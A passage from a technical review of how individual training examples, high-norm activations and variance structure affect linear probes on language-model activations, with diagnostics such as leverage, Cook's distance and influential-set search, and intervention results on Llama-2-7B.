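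Replacing the ordinary averages with an estimator by Lee and Valiant removed most of the damage, except when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. This estimator gives less weight to points far from the centre. Most of the other robust estimators tested did not help.

**Least squares and ridge.** The slope of squared loss is proportional to the gap between the score and the label, whether the score is too low or too high. A long activation can therefore change the fitted probe by scoring too far on the correct side. Suppose ordinary positives score 1, matching their label, and another positive points the same way but is ten times as long. It scores 10, so its error is 9. A mislabelled example of ordinary length that scores 1 with a label of −1 has an error of 2. To reduce the larger error, least squares shrinks its weight along the direction that separates the classes. The long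 example at (−1, 100) avoided this effect only because its extra length lay along a coordinate with no weight.

In logistic regression, the size of the slope is the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label. It never exceeds 1, and for a correctly classified example it shrinks almost exponentially as the score moves away from the boundary. If we lengthen an example with a score of 3 without changing its direction or the probe, its pull before the Hessian is its new length times the slope at its new score, with the original length counted as 1.

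| Length | Pull if labelled correctly | Pull if mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 2.0 |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹² | 10 |

A long example that is clearly on the right side has almost no influence on the fit, while a mislabelled one pulls harder on the weights the longer it is. The resulting change in the weights is limited, because once the example is long enough for the fit to accommodate it, the slope of the loss falls and extra length makes little further difference. Cancelling a score of −3r for an example of length r takes a change of 3 in the weight along its direction, whatever r is.

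This protection for correctly labelled examples works only if the score grows with the length. At (−1, 100), almost all the length is perpendicular to the ideal probe direction. With no weight on the second coordinate, the example scores −2.8 like any other negative, and the slope of the loss at that score is 0.057. Multiplying the slope by the second coordinate, 100, gives a pull of 5.7 on that coordinate's weight, with no opposing pull from the other examples. This pull turned the penalised logistic probe in the worked example even though the label was correct.

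Cui found that an example's influence in logistic regression falls, on average, with its distance from the decision boundary. The theory matched simulations that used twice as many examples as coordinates, and experiments on images of digits and chest X-rays showed a similar pattern. But the theory assumes Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction. In 4,096 dimensions, such vectors have a length of about 64, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The result therefore covers examples of nearly equal length, and we can't tell from it how much influence a spike token would have.

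### Isolated long vectors and groups of them

Suppose every example is perpendicular to every other. A ridge probe then treats each one separately. An example of length r has

leverage = r²/(r² + λ)

and if its label is +1 or −1, it contributes a vector of length

r/(r² + λ)

to the weights. Leverage keeps rising with r, but the contribution to the weights is largest at r = √λ and then falls. With λ at 10,000, the values are:

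| Length r | Leverage | Contribution to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The penalty keeps the weight small for a short vector, and a long vector needs only a small weight because its own length multiplies it. Examples with norms near √λ, rather than the longest ones, therefore have the most influence on the direction of this ridge probe. The small weight from a long vector still shifts the scores of later activations that are equally long in the same direction. The shift is r times r/(r² + λ), which is the leverage. With r at 1,000, the training label almost entirely determines what that direction contributes to their scores.

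Real activations are not all perpendicular, and spike tokens in particular point nearly the same way. If m examples of length r share a direction that no other example has any extent in, the leverage of each is

r²/(mr² + λ)

which is close to 1/m when they are long. Fifty identical spikes have a leverage of about 0.02 each, however large their norm. Their combined weight along the shared direction is mr/(mr² + λ) times their average label, so it is zero if half are positive and half negative.

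Such a group can turn a mean-difference probe much further than a least-squares probe. Suppose each class has 1,000 examples, and 20 positives and 30 negatives are spikes of length 1,000 in the same direction. Along that direction, the spikes add 20 to the positive average and 30 to the negative average, a difference of 10. If the ordinary class difference is perpendicular to this direction and has length 2, the mean-difference probe turns by 79°. Least squares gives the spike direction a weight of about −0.0002, which is the spikes' average label of −0.2 divided by their length of 1,000. This weight adds −0.2 to a spike's score and almost nothing to the scores of other examples.

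A small imbalance in how often the classes produce spikes can ruin a mean-difference probe, while least squares mostly limits the effect to the spikes themselves. Removing one spike at a time would not reveal the problem, because the other 49 keep the probe where it is. Finding a group of spikes that together shift the probe requires a search for influential sets.

### When lengths vary across the whole dataset

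Uneven lengths can also make a probe less accurate when no single example stands out. Mourtada proved an exact formula for least squares when the true relation is linear and the labels contain noise of variance σ². The excess error is the squared error beyond that of the best linear predictor. The smallest worst-case value that any method can guarantee is

σ² × the average of h/(1 − h)

where h is the leverage of one further example among all n + 1, and least squares achieves it. The average of h is always d/(n + 1), but h/(1 − h) rises ever more steeply as h approaches 1. If every leverage is 0.5, the average is 1. If half are 0.1 and half are 0.9, it is about 4.6. In the uneven case a smaller number of examples determines the fit, so noise in their labels does more harm.

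Statisticians often model uneven lengths with an elliptical distribution. They draw a vector z with independent coordinates, apply a fixed matrix to set the covariance, and scale the result by a separate random number ζ. Suppose ζ² is 0.1 for half the examples and 1.9 for the rest. The longer activations are then typically 4.4 times as long as the shorter ones, but the average squared length and the covariance matrix are the same as if ζ were always 1.

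Combining this model with Mourtada's formula shows how much uneven lengths increase the error. With many coordinates and twice as many examples as coordinates, the leverages approach cζ²/(1 + cζ²), where the constant c makes their average 0.5. The short examples have a leverage of about 0.19 and the long ones 0.81. The excess error is about 2.3σ², compared with σ² for equal lengths. A researcher who looked only at the covariance matrix would see no difference between the dataset with uneven lengths and the one with equal lengths.

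*On the impact of predictor geometry on the performance* (El Karoui, 2018) studies a broad class of ridge-penalised regressions on elliptical data, where the numbers of examples and coordinates grow together. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) summarises the result for data with equal variance in every direction. The limiting error depends on the distribution of ζ, which sets how much the examples vary in length, but does not change if the Gaussian coordinates of z are replaced with other independent ones of the same mean and variance. The 2024 paper also describes a similar dependence on ζ in classification.

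Many precise predictions about high-dimensional fits assume that the data are Gaussian or behave as if they were. For example, *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (El Karoui, 2013) proves an exact limit for the error in the weights, assuming independent coordinates. The proof allows non-Gaussian coordinates, but its conditions still force the examples to have nearly equal norms. Such formulas do not apply to activations whose norms vary widely, even with the correct covariance matrix.

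*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* shows that fitted weights can be Gaussian even when Gaussian data would not give the same error. In Lei and colleagues' elliptical model, the size of the weights depends on the distribution of ζ, but each individual weight is still approximately normally distributed under their conditions. An approximately normal spread in one weight over repeated fits is therefore not evidence that the Gaussian error formula applies.

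Equal lengths alone would not guarantee Gaussian behaviour either. Mai and Liao prove that, even without a random ζ, classification error can depend on more than the class averages and covariances when the features that carry the label are not Gaussian within each class.

It is an open question how closely the elliptical model describes language-model activations. The model assumes that length is independent of direction, which could be a fair approximation for ordinary tokens whose norms vary moderately. It describes spike tokens poorly because their extra length lies almost entirely along one direction. The calculation for groups of long vectors is a better guide for those tokens.

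## Finding the training examples that decide a probe

Statisticians have many ways to measure how much a single example affects a regression. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, called the number of measures bewildering and concluded that three of them and some plots were enough. No published study appears to have applied these measures to the training examples of a language-model probe. In the closest work, which has different aims, Anderson and colleagues deliberately corrupted training data, and *Concept Influence* (2026) uses probes to find which of a language model's own training examples caused an unwanted behaviour. The formulas for the measures are established results about linear fits, but most advice on using them for probes is inferred.

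### Removing one example at a time

An example can be unusual in its label or in its position. Penn State's course text *Influential Points* uses "outlier" only for an example whose label is far from the model's prediction, whatever its leverage. The standard diagnostics combine these two properties in different ways. In the table, eᵢ is the label minus the fitted value, hᵢ is the leverage, s² is the estimated variance of the errors, and the subscript (−i) means computed without example i. The probe has d weights and a constant.

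| Diagnostic | Formula | Question it answers | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | hᵢ | How strongly could this example's label set its own fitted value? | Ignores what the label is |
| Studentised residual | tᵢ = eᵢ / (s₍₋ᵢ₎ √(1 − hᵢ)) | How surprising is the label to a probe trained on the other examples? | Can be large for an example that barely changes the probe |
| Cook's distance | eᵢ² hᵢ / ((d + 1) s² (1 − hᵢ)²) | How much do the scores of all training examples change without this one? | Can miss a change in the probe's direction |
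| DFFITS | tᵢ √(hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)) | How much does the example's own score change, in standard errors? | Ignores the other examples' scores |
| DFBETA | w − w₍₋ᵢ₎ | How much does each weight change? | Gives thousands of numbers per example |

Cook's distance can miss a change in a probe's direction because it weights each change in the probe by how much the activations vary along that change. In the birth-year activations, a change in the weight along the direction of greatest variance would add about 6,700 times as much to Cook's distance as an equal change along the ridge probe's direction. An example could therefore rotate the probe considerably toward low-variance directions and still have a small Cook's distance. A researcher who cares about the direction should compute the angle between w and w₍₋ᵢ₎, using the leave-one-out formula for ridge regression to get w₍₋ᵢ₎ without refitting.

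The usual cutoffs also fail for probes. A common rule flags any example with more than twice the average leverage. The birth-year probe has 6,400 training prompts and 4,097 fitted numbers, which puts that threshold at 1.28, but leverage can't exceed 1. SAS's *The REG Procedure*, a statistics manual, gives a cutoff of 2/√n for DFBETAS, which is DFBETA divided by the weight's standard error. This probe has 26 million DFBETAS values, and well over a million would exceed the cutoff even in well-behaved data.

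If an example's leverage is exactly 1, its error is zero and the formulas for Cook's distance and the studentised residual become 0/0. This happens to the long activation in the worked example, and to every example when an unpenalised probe can fit any labels. A ridge penalty keeps all leverages below 1, so the leave-one-out error eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ(λ)) is always defined.

### Logistic probes

In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) adapted these measures to logistic regression after noting that its fit is extremely sensitive to outlying labels and extreme inputs. They take little extra work to compute because they reuse quantities from the fit. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* gives versions that use pᵢ, the fitted probability that example i is positive, and W, a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

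| Diagnostic | Formula |
|---|---|
| Leverage | hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹xᵢ |
| Pearson residual | rᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) |
| Counterpart of Cook's distance | Cᵢ = rᵢ² hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)² |
| Change in the weights | (XᵀWX)⁻¹xᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ) |

The last formula is an approximation because it takes a single step from the full fit towards the fit without example i, instead of retraining the probe.

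Logistic leverage is a poor guide to which activations are far from the rest. SAS warns that it can shrink greatly when the fitted probability is below about 0.1 or above 0.9. In the worked example, ordinary positives score 2.8 and have a factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of about 0.05. A positive ten times as long in the same direction would score 28, and its factor would be below 10⁻¹², so its leverage would be almost zero even though it is the longest activation along that direction. The low value correctly reflects the example's small effect on the current fit, but a researcher looking for long activations would miss it unless they used norms or ridge leverage instead.

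Pregibon's formulas assume an unpenalised fit, so they do not work when the classes separate perfectly, as they often do with thousands of coordinates. For a penalised probe with the averaged loss, XᵀWX becomes XᵀWX + 2nλI. SAS gives no cutoffs for the logistic measures because their distributions are generally unknown. It suggests plotting the measures and looking for extreme points.

### How influence varies without outliers

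Some examples will have more influence than others even in well-behaved data. Cui derived the distribution of influence for penalised fits with similar numbers of examples and coordinates. Besides Gaussian activations with equal variance in every direction, the theory assumes labels that depend on each activation's score along a true direction. It measures influence by

DFBETAᵢ = n‖w − w₍₋ᵢ₎‖²

so one number summarises the change in all the weights. As n and d grow in proportion, the distribution of these values across the training set approaches that of

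V₂ ((r − g) / V₁)²

In this formula, g is the example's score from a probe trained without it, and r is its score after the probe has trained on it too. The score g and the example's score along the true direction together follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The score r minimises

loss(r) + (r − g)² / (2V₁)

V₁ and V₂ are the traces of H⁻¹ and H⁻² divided by n, where H is the Hessian of the average loss plus its penalty. At the minimum, (r − g)/V₁ is the negative of the slope of the loss at r, so an example's influence is V₂ times the square of this slope.

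On average, a training example's influence on the probe falls with distance from the decision boundary, because most distant examples are on the correct side and have little influence. The few on the wrong side have a lot. A researcher who inspects only examples near the boundary would miss these confident mistakes, and mislabelled examples tend to be among them.

For squared loss, the influences are distributed like a squared normal variable times a constant proportional to the probe's test error. The most influential 1% of examples would then account for about 8% of the total influence, which is a rough baseline for a least-squares or ridge probe. If the top 1% account for half the total, something other than ordinary variation is concentrating the influence.

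The image checks used two tasks, telling odd from even digits in the MNIST dataset and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Cui trained a small network on one part of the data and fitted a linear classifier to its features on another. Cui then added artificial points to the classifier's training set one at a time, rather than removing real examples, and measured how the test error changed. The checks support the general pattern, but their measure of influence differs from the theorem's.

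Simplifying the formula with V₂ removes the effect of length. Before that, the squared slope is multiplied by xᵢᵀH₍₋ᵢ₎⁻²xᵢ / n, which is nearly the same for all examples only because their norms are nearly equal. In real activations, this factor grows with the square of the length, so an activation ten times as long as another, with the same direction and slope, would have 100 times the influence.

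### Masking

Removing one spike from a large group barely changes a probe, because the remaining spikes still pull the fit towards them. Statisticians call this masking. The pull also gives the spikes small errors, and the distorted fit can make ordinary examples look wrong, which is called swamping. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) shows both effects on simulated data. An ordinary fit hid the contaminated examples and made regular ones look anomalous, while a robust fit did neither.

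Massive activations tend to mask one another's influence because they point in nearly the same direction. Suppose 50 positive examples are spikes of length 1,000 along a direction that no other example uses, and a ridge probe has λ = 10,000 and labels of +1 and −1. Each spike has a leverage of 0.02 and an error of 0.0002, so it looks unimportant by both measures. Together, the spikes add almost 1 to the score of any later activation of the same length and direction, which is enough to classify it as positive. Removing one spike changes that contribution by about 0.000004, while removing all 50 eliminates it.

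Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the general formula for c identical examples with leverage h each. Removing all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. This ratio is always greater than c, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. Long spikes come very close to that limit. For the 50 spikes, the ratio is about 245,000.

Statisticians have tested methods for finding several outliers at once, but mostly on small problems. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) notes that most published examples have ten or fewer dimensions. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) is an exception. One of its simulations replaces 10 of 100 observations with a tight cluster of influential ones, designed to make a leave-one-out measure for high-dimensional data fail.

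### The smallest set that changes a conclusion

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, search for influential sets directly. They choose a conclusion, such as the sign of an effect, and ask how much it can change if they drop at most a small fraction of the data, such as 1%. They define the most influential set as the one whose removal changes the conclusion most. Trying every set is impractical even for small datasets. With 400 examples, there are over a billion ways to remove four, and refitting for each would take 33 years at one second per fit.

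Their approximation gives every example a weight of 1 and calculates how the quantity of interest responds to a small change in each weight. For least squares, if the quantity is the probe's score on a chosen activation u, the response to example i's weight is

ψᵢ = uᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ eᵢ

Removing a set of examples should change the score by about minus the sum of their ψ values. The approximate most influential set for raising the score can therefore be found by sorting the examples and taking those with the most negative values. The researcher then refits the probe without them. If the refit reverses the conclusion, the conclusion is fragile, even if the approximation used to find the set was crude.

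In a study of small loans in Mexico, a single household out of 16,500 determined the sign of the estimated effect on profits. Other published results in economics changed sign when Broderick and colleagues dropped less than 1% of the data. This sensitivity can arise without outliers, even in a correct model with a large dataset, if the effect is small relative to the noise. Trimming extreme outcomes did not always reduce it.

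A researcher applying this to a probe needs a quantity whose slope is not zero at the original fit. Hu and colleagues point out that the squared distance between the old and new weights has a slope of zero there, so every example gets a score of zero. The cosine between the old and new probe directions has the same problem because it is at its maximum at that point. AUROC changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope. Better choices include the cosine with a fixed reference direction, the score of one important activation, or the gap between the average held-out scores of the two classes.

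#### Where the approximation fails

The approximation omits the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ), so it underestimates the effect of removing an example most when that example has high leverage. In the worked example, the long activation has a leverage of 0.81 in the penalised logistic fit and gives the probe a weight of −0.043 on the second coordinate. The approximation predicts that removing this activation would change the weight by 0.008, about a fifth of the true effect.

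Correcting each example for leverage does not solve the problem, because the effects of several examples do not add up. Similar examples can have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, as in masking. Other pairs partly cancel out, so removing both changes the result less than removing one.

A greedy search handles many of these cases by removing the most influential example, refitting, recalculating every influence and repeating. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, it found sets with more influence than those found by one-pass selection for linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on least squares, including cases with a distant clump of points or a single point with extreme leverage and small error. Greedy search with exact leave-one-out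 effects was the only method that passed every test. Removing 1% of 6,400 training examples this way takes 64 refits, which is practical for a ridge probe.

Greedy search can still fail, because it never puts an example back. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show a case with five points in which the most influential set of three leaves out the most influential single point. In data from a loan trial in Mongolia, one early choice left the greedy search well short of the true maximum for larger sets. In their other datasets, it usually came close to the maximum effect, even when it chose different examples from those in the most influential set. Huang and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because they tested only whether a small set could reverse the sign.

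#### Exact search for one weight

Konrad and Kuschnig solved the problem exactly for a regression with one input x and one slope β. Removing a set S changes the slope by

β − β₍₋S₎ = (sum of xᵢeᵢ over S) / (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining examples)

A set can be influential because its examples have large errors that shift the slope in the same direction, or because removing them leaves little variation in x to constrain the slope. To find the most influential set of size k, the algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible change in the slope. It selects the k examples with the highest values of xᵢeᵢ + ηxᵢ², calculates the change from removing them, and uses that change as the next guess, repeating until the set stops changing. In small problems, its result always matched that of an exhaustive search. Choosing 100,000 examples out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds.

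In one application that resembles probing, they predicted human ratings of how similar two sentences are from the cosine between the sentences' frozen embeddings, using 5,749 pairs. Raising the prediction for one moderately similar pair from 0.58 to above 1 required removing at least 4,211 pairs, or 73% of the data. This regression has only one slope, so its stability is weak evidence about the stability of a probe with thousands of weights. The exact method could apply to a probe if the researcher fixed the probe's direction and fitted only the slope that relates scores to labels, but it does not cover refitting every weight.

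The search is simpler for a mean-difference probe. Its weight along a fixed direction u is the average of u·x among the positives minus the average among the negatives. If the number of examples to remove from each class is fixed, the set whose removal lowers this weight most consists of the positives with the largest u·x and the negatives with the smallest. Sorting each class by u·x finds this set exactly. If u is the spike direction, a whole group of spikes appears at one end of the sorted list, and masking does not hide them.

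#### Fragile results and proofs of robustness

Finding a small set of examples whose removal reverses a result proves that the result is fragile, but a failed search does not prove it robust, because the search may have missed a smaller set. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) found published studies that had mistaken a failed search for proof of robustness. In one regression with 48 coefficients and 504 observations, the first-order method had suggested that reversing the result required removing at least 19% of the data, but Freund and Hopkins reversed it by removing less than 6%.

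They also tried to prove that no smaller set exists. This often worked for regressions with two or three coefficients, but not for the 48-coefficient study. A separate method proved that at least 10% of the examples had to be removed in a synthetic regression with four coefficients and 1,000 Gaussian examples, but it did not help with real data. A probe on the residual stream has thousands of weights, so current methods are unlikely to prove that it doesn't depend on a few examples, though they can show when it does.

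### A procedure for checking a probe

The first check is to plot the norms of the training activations by class and by type of token (first tokens, punctuation, chat-template tokens and ordinary words). The plot shows whether any activations have unusually large norms and whether one class has more of them. If the norms differ between classes, the probe should also be compared with one that uses only the norm.

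Next, the researcher computes ridge leverage after subtracting the average activation, using the λ of the fitted probe. With fewer examples than coordinates, it is faster to take the diagonal of

XXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

which only requires inverting a matrix with one row per example. There is no tested cutoff for probes, so it makes sense to inspect the highest 1% and note their tokens, labels and source texts. For a logistic probe, this calculation finds unusual activations, and Pregibon's one-step formula estimates how much each one changes the weights. If the dataset is too large for these calculations, *Influence Sketching* (2016) describes a version of Cook's distance for logistic and other regressions that uses random projections to reduce the cost.

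The researcher then ranks the training examples by norm, by leverage and by influence, and refits the probe without the top 1% of each ranking. Each refit should keep the original λ, so that the effect of a different penalty isn't mistaken for the effect of removing the examples. Refitting without a random set of the same size, repeated several times, gives a baseline for how much the probe changes. Every refit should be evaluated on the same test set, including its high-norm activations.

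Three comparisons with the original probe are useful, because each can reveal a change that the others miss:

- The angle between the two probe directions matters if the researcher claims to have found the model's own direction for a property.
- Held-out AUROC shows whether the probe still ranks examples correctly. It should be reported separately for long and ordinary activations, since a few long ones hardly affect the overall figure.
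- Individual scores show which test examples change class. They matter most for a detector that has to judge single cases.

In the worked example, removing the large-norm negative rotates the mean-difference probe by 45°. AUROC on ordinary examples stays at 1, but the score of a later positive at (1, 100) changes from −198 to 2.

Finally, the researcher repeats the refits with whole groups removed, because activations from one document or prompt template can be nearly identical and mask one another. Konrad and Kuschnig advise checking influential sets for duplicates and common sources, and *Concept Influence* also suggests that filtering related groups of data may work better than filtering single examples. Spikes form another natural group, even when they come from different documents. For a ridge probe, the effect of removing any known group S is exactly

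w − w₍₋S₎ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ (I − H_S)⁻¹ e_S

where X_S and e_S contain the group's activations and errors, and H_S is the part of the ridge hat matrix for those examples. The inverse of I − H_S accounts for the way group members support one another, so this calculation is not subject to masking within the group. It can still miss a second group that supports the first. Documents should also stay entirely within either the training set or the test set, or near-copies of an influential example can make the probe look accurate on new data.

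### What to do with influential examples

The simplest case is an error in the data, such as a wrong label or an activation read at the wrong token, which the researcher can fix before refitting the probe. But checking only the flagged examples may bias the result, because errors that fit the probe stay in the data. Checking a random sample as well gives an estimate of how many errors remain.

Excluding an activation is reasonable when it cannot contain information about the property, as a sentence's first token cannot show whether the sentence is true, or when it falls outside the probe's intended use. The exclusion rule should depend on something known without the label, such as token position, and should also apply when the probe is in use. If a monitor will run on activations with large norms, removing them from training and testing makes its reported performance look better without making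 it more reliable.

A robust loss keeps all the examples but limits the effect of large errors. Huber's loss, for example, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its slope is bounded. An example with a large activation norm can still have a large effect, because its gradient is the slope times the activation. It can also shift the fit toward its own label, which keeps its error small. Least trimmed squares fits only the examples with the smallest squared errors. But if the probe can match every label, no example has a large error to trim. The method can then help only if the probe has a ridge penalty or uses fewer coordinates.

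Experiments on language models give some support for using robust averages in mean-difference probes, although they measured steering rather than probe accuracy. Anderson and colleagues found that steering mostly tolerated corruption of 10 to 20% of the training pairs, even with ordinary averages. When the corruption was random text, Lee and Valiant's estimator performed as well as an average of only the good examples until the corrupted share passed 30%. The estimator had almost no effect on clean data. It did worse when the two behaviours were similar, possibly because it gives less weight to good examples that overlap with the bad ones.

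An influential example may also be correct and important. Konrad and Kuschnig note that an influential set can reflect contamination, but also a distinct subgroup or a real scientific signal. Suppose 1% of the statements in a truth dataset are negated, such as "Chicago is not in Canada", and most of the rest are plain. The negated statements might have high leverage because they are rare, and large errors because the probe has learned something closer to whether a city and a country belong together than whether the statement is true. Deleting them would make the classes easier to separate, but it would also remove the evidence that the probe was not tracking truth. It would be better to collect more negated statements.

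Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a result that a few examples can overturn as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, rather than discarding it. The equivalent for a probe is to report the fits with and without the influential examples, the rule used to remove them, the angle between the two directions, and the test examples whose classification changed. If the two probes have the same AUROC but point in different directions, they still support the claim that the property is decodable, but they don't identify a single direction for it.

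## Directions of large and small variance, and the regularisation penalty

Two probes can have the same accuracy but point in very different directions, even when no small group of training examples is responsible. One common cause is that activations vary more along some directions than others. Without a penalty on the weights, noise in the training sample is enough to give a probe large weights on directions where the activations barely vary.

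### The weight on each direction

For least squares and ridge regression, the weight on each principal direction has a simple formula. Subtract the averages from the activations and the target, and let zᵢ be example i's coordinate along one principal direction. Coordinates along different principal directions are uncorrelated over the training set, so their cross terms in the squared error sum to zero. The fit therefore splits into a separate problem for each direction, which is to minimise

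Σᵢ (w zᵢ − yᵢ)² + λw²

Setting the slope to zero and dividing by n gives

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and σ² is the variance along the direction. Least squares is the case λ = 0.

λ/n acts as a soft threshold on variance. The ridge weight is almost the same as the least-squares weight in directions where the variance is far above λ/n, but much smaller than it where the variance is far below. In those low-variance directions, the ridge weight is close to nc/λ, where c is the direction's covariance with the target. In the birth-year experiment of Emneby and colleagues, λ was 10,000 and n was 8,000, so the threshold was 1.25. A direction with no covariance with the target gets no weight, however much the activations vary along it.

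### Noise in low-variance directions

Suppose a direction has no relation to the target. Its covariance in a finite sample will still not be exactly zero. The typical size is σσ_y/√n, where σ_y is the standard deviation of the target. Dividing by σ² gives a typical least-squares weight of

σ_y / (σ√n)

which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. With a ridge penalty, the divisor cannot fall below λ/n, so the weight goes to zero instead. The table applies the two formulas to 8,000 examples, a target of variance one and λ = 10,000.

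| Variance along the direction | Typical least-squares weight from noise | Typical ridge weight from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25,570 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 1.25 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Each direction unrelated to the target lowers the least-squares training error by about σ_y²/n, whatever the direction's variance. With 4,096 directions and 8,000 examples, least squares would therefore fit about 51% of the variance of a random target. Low-variance directions contribute as much to this false fit as high-variance ones, but their weights are much larger and dominate the probe direction.

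### Testing the directions by intervention

Emneby and colleagues tested whether this happens in real networks by comparing a least-squares probe, a ridge probe and a reference direction. They found the reference direction using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until changing the activation along it has the intended effect on the network's output.

One network was a four-layer transformer with 64 coordinates that Shai and colleagues had trained on a three-state hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires the probability of each state given the symbols so far, known as the belief state. Both the belief state and the correct output for it have exact formulas. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the belief state on all 9,840 sequences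 of one to eight symbols, weighting each sequence by its probability. They then moved activations along the probe directions to shift the belief and compared the network's output with the correct one.

The other network was Llama-2-7B, with activations taken from layer 8 at the last token of a person's name, in prompts that ended with "was born in 19". The model's probabilities for the next digit gave an expected decade of birth. Each test replaced the component of one person's activation along a direction with the same component from a second person's activation, then measured the squared difference between the model's expected decade and the second person's true one.

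| Network | Direction | Error in predicting the target | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Reference | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
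| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Reference | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

(The belief state has two degrees of freedom, so the angles for the small transformer compare planes rather than single directions.)

In both networks, the least-squares probe predicted the target best on the data used to fit it but had almost no effect on the output. On Llama, its intervention error was 13.7, or a typical miss of 3.7 decades, the same as leaving the activations alone. The ridge direction reduced the miss to 2.7 decades and the reference direction reduced it to 2.5, so even the best direction gave only partial control. The reference direction also predicted birth year poorly, with an error of 0.69, compared with 1 for always guessing the average.

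The least-squares swaps on Llama were also much smaller. Judging by the variances, two random people would typically differ by about 0.2 along the least-squares direction and 2.8 along the ridge direction. To check whether the heavily weighted components could matter in combination, Emneby and colleagues looked for any direction with a clear effect in the space spanned by the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights. They found none, although these components held only 35% of the probe's squared weight.

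Most of the principal directions in Llama had no detectable covariance with birth year. Emneby and colleagues found the directions on half the prompts and measured their covariances with birth year on the other half. Of the 4,096 covariances, 3,976 were within three standard errors of zero. Noise alone would put about 11 outside that range, but 120 were, so a small minority of directions probably had a real relation to birth year.

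Testing on held-out data revealed the bad probe on Llama but not the one in the small transformer. There the least-squares probe had a held-out error of 0.00043, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, yet it had almost no effect on the output. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the probes in the main experiment were fitted to every possible sequence. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues leave open why such directions covary with the belief state. A stable relation too small to affect the network can still improve a probe's predictions on new data.

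The evidence for ridge is weaker than the evidence against least squares. Emneby and colleagues chose each λ from about a dozen candidates by its intervention error, so the ridge probe benefited from the same kind of data that trained the reference. They argue that the small angle between the probe and the reference is still informative, because each candidate was fitted only to predict the target. They do not report which direction a penalty chosen by held-out error would have given. The language-model results cover one property in one model, and the theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes are logistic. The formula also implies that ridge could fail if a network uses a direction with very low variance, because the penalty will suppress that direction along with the noise.

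### What standardisation does to the penalty

Standardisation makes no difference to the predictions of an unpenalised least-squares probe, but it changes which weights a penalty discourages. If a coordinate has standard deviation sⱼ and its standardised version has weight uⱼ, the weight on the original coordinate is

wⱼ = uⱼ / sⱼ

so a penalty on Σⱼ uⱼ² is a penalty on Σⱼ sⱼ²wⱼ². A large weight on a low-variance coordinate then costs very little.

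Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, a target of variance one and two uncorrelated coordinates. Coordinate A has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target. Coordinate B has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relation to the target, but a chance correlation of 0.03 in this sample. With λ = 1,000, the fits are:

| Fit | Weight on A | Weight on B | Angle from A |
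|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.25 | 3 | 85° |
| Ridge on original activations | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.1° |
| Ridge on standardised activations, in standardised units | 0.25 | 0.015 | 3° |
| The same probe in original units | 0.125 | 1.5 | 85° |

The standardised probe's scores are fine, because B typically changes them by only 0.015, compared with 0.25 for A. Its direction in the original space, however, is as bad as that of least squares. Without the division by sⱼ, the direction would appear to be only 3° from A, which would hide the problem. But a direction in standardised units can't be added to an activation or compared with a direction from the original space.

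When coordinates are uncorrelated, this happens at every penalty. The standardised ridge weight, converted back, is

wⱼ = (cⱼ / sⱼ²) / (1 + λ/n)

which is the least-squares weight multiplied by the same factor for every coordinate. The penalty shrinks the probe without turning it. Coordinates in real activations are correlated, so some protection remains, because ridge still suppresses combinations of standardised coordinates that vary little. This case against standardisation is an inference from the formula, and the size of the effect in language models is unknown.

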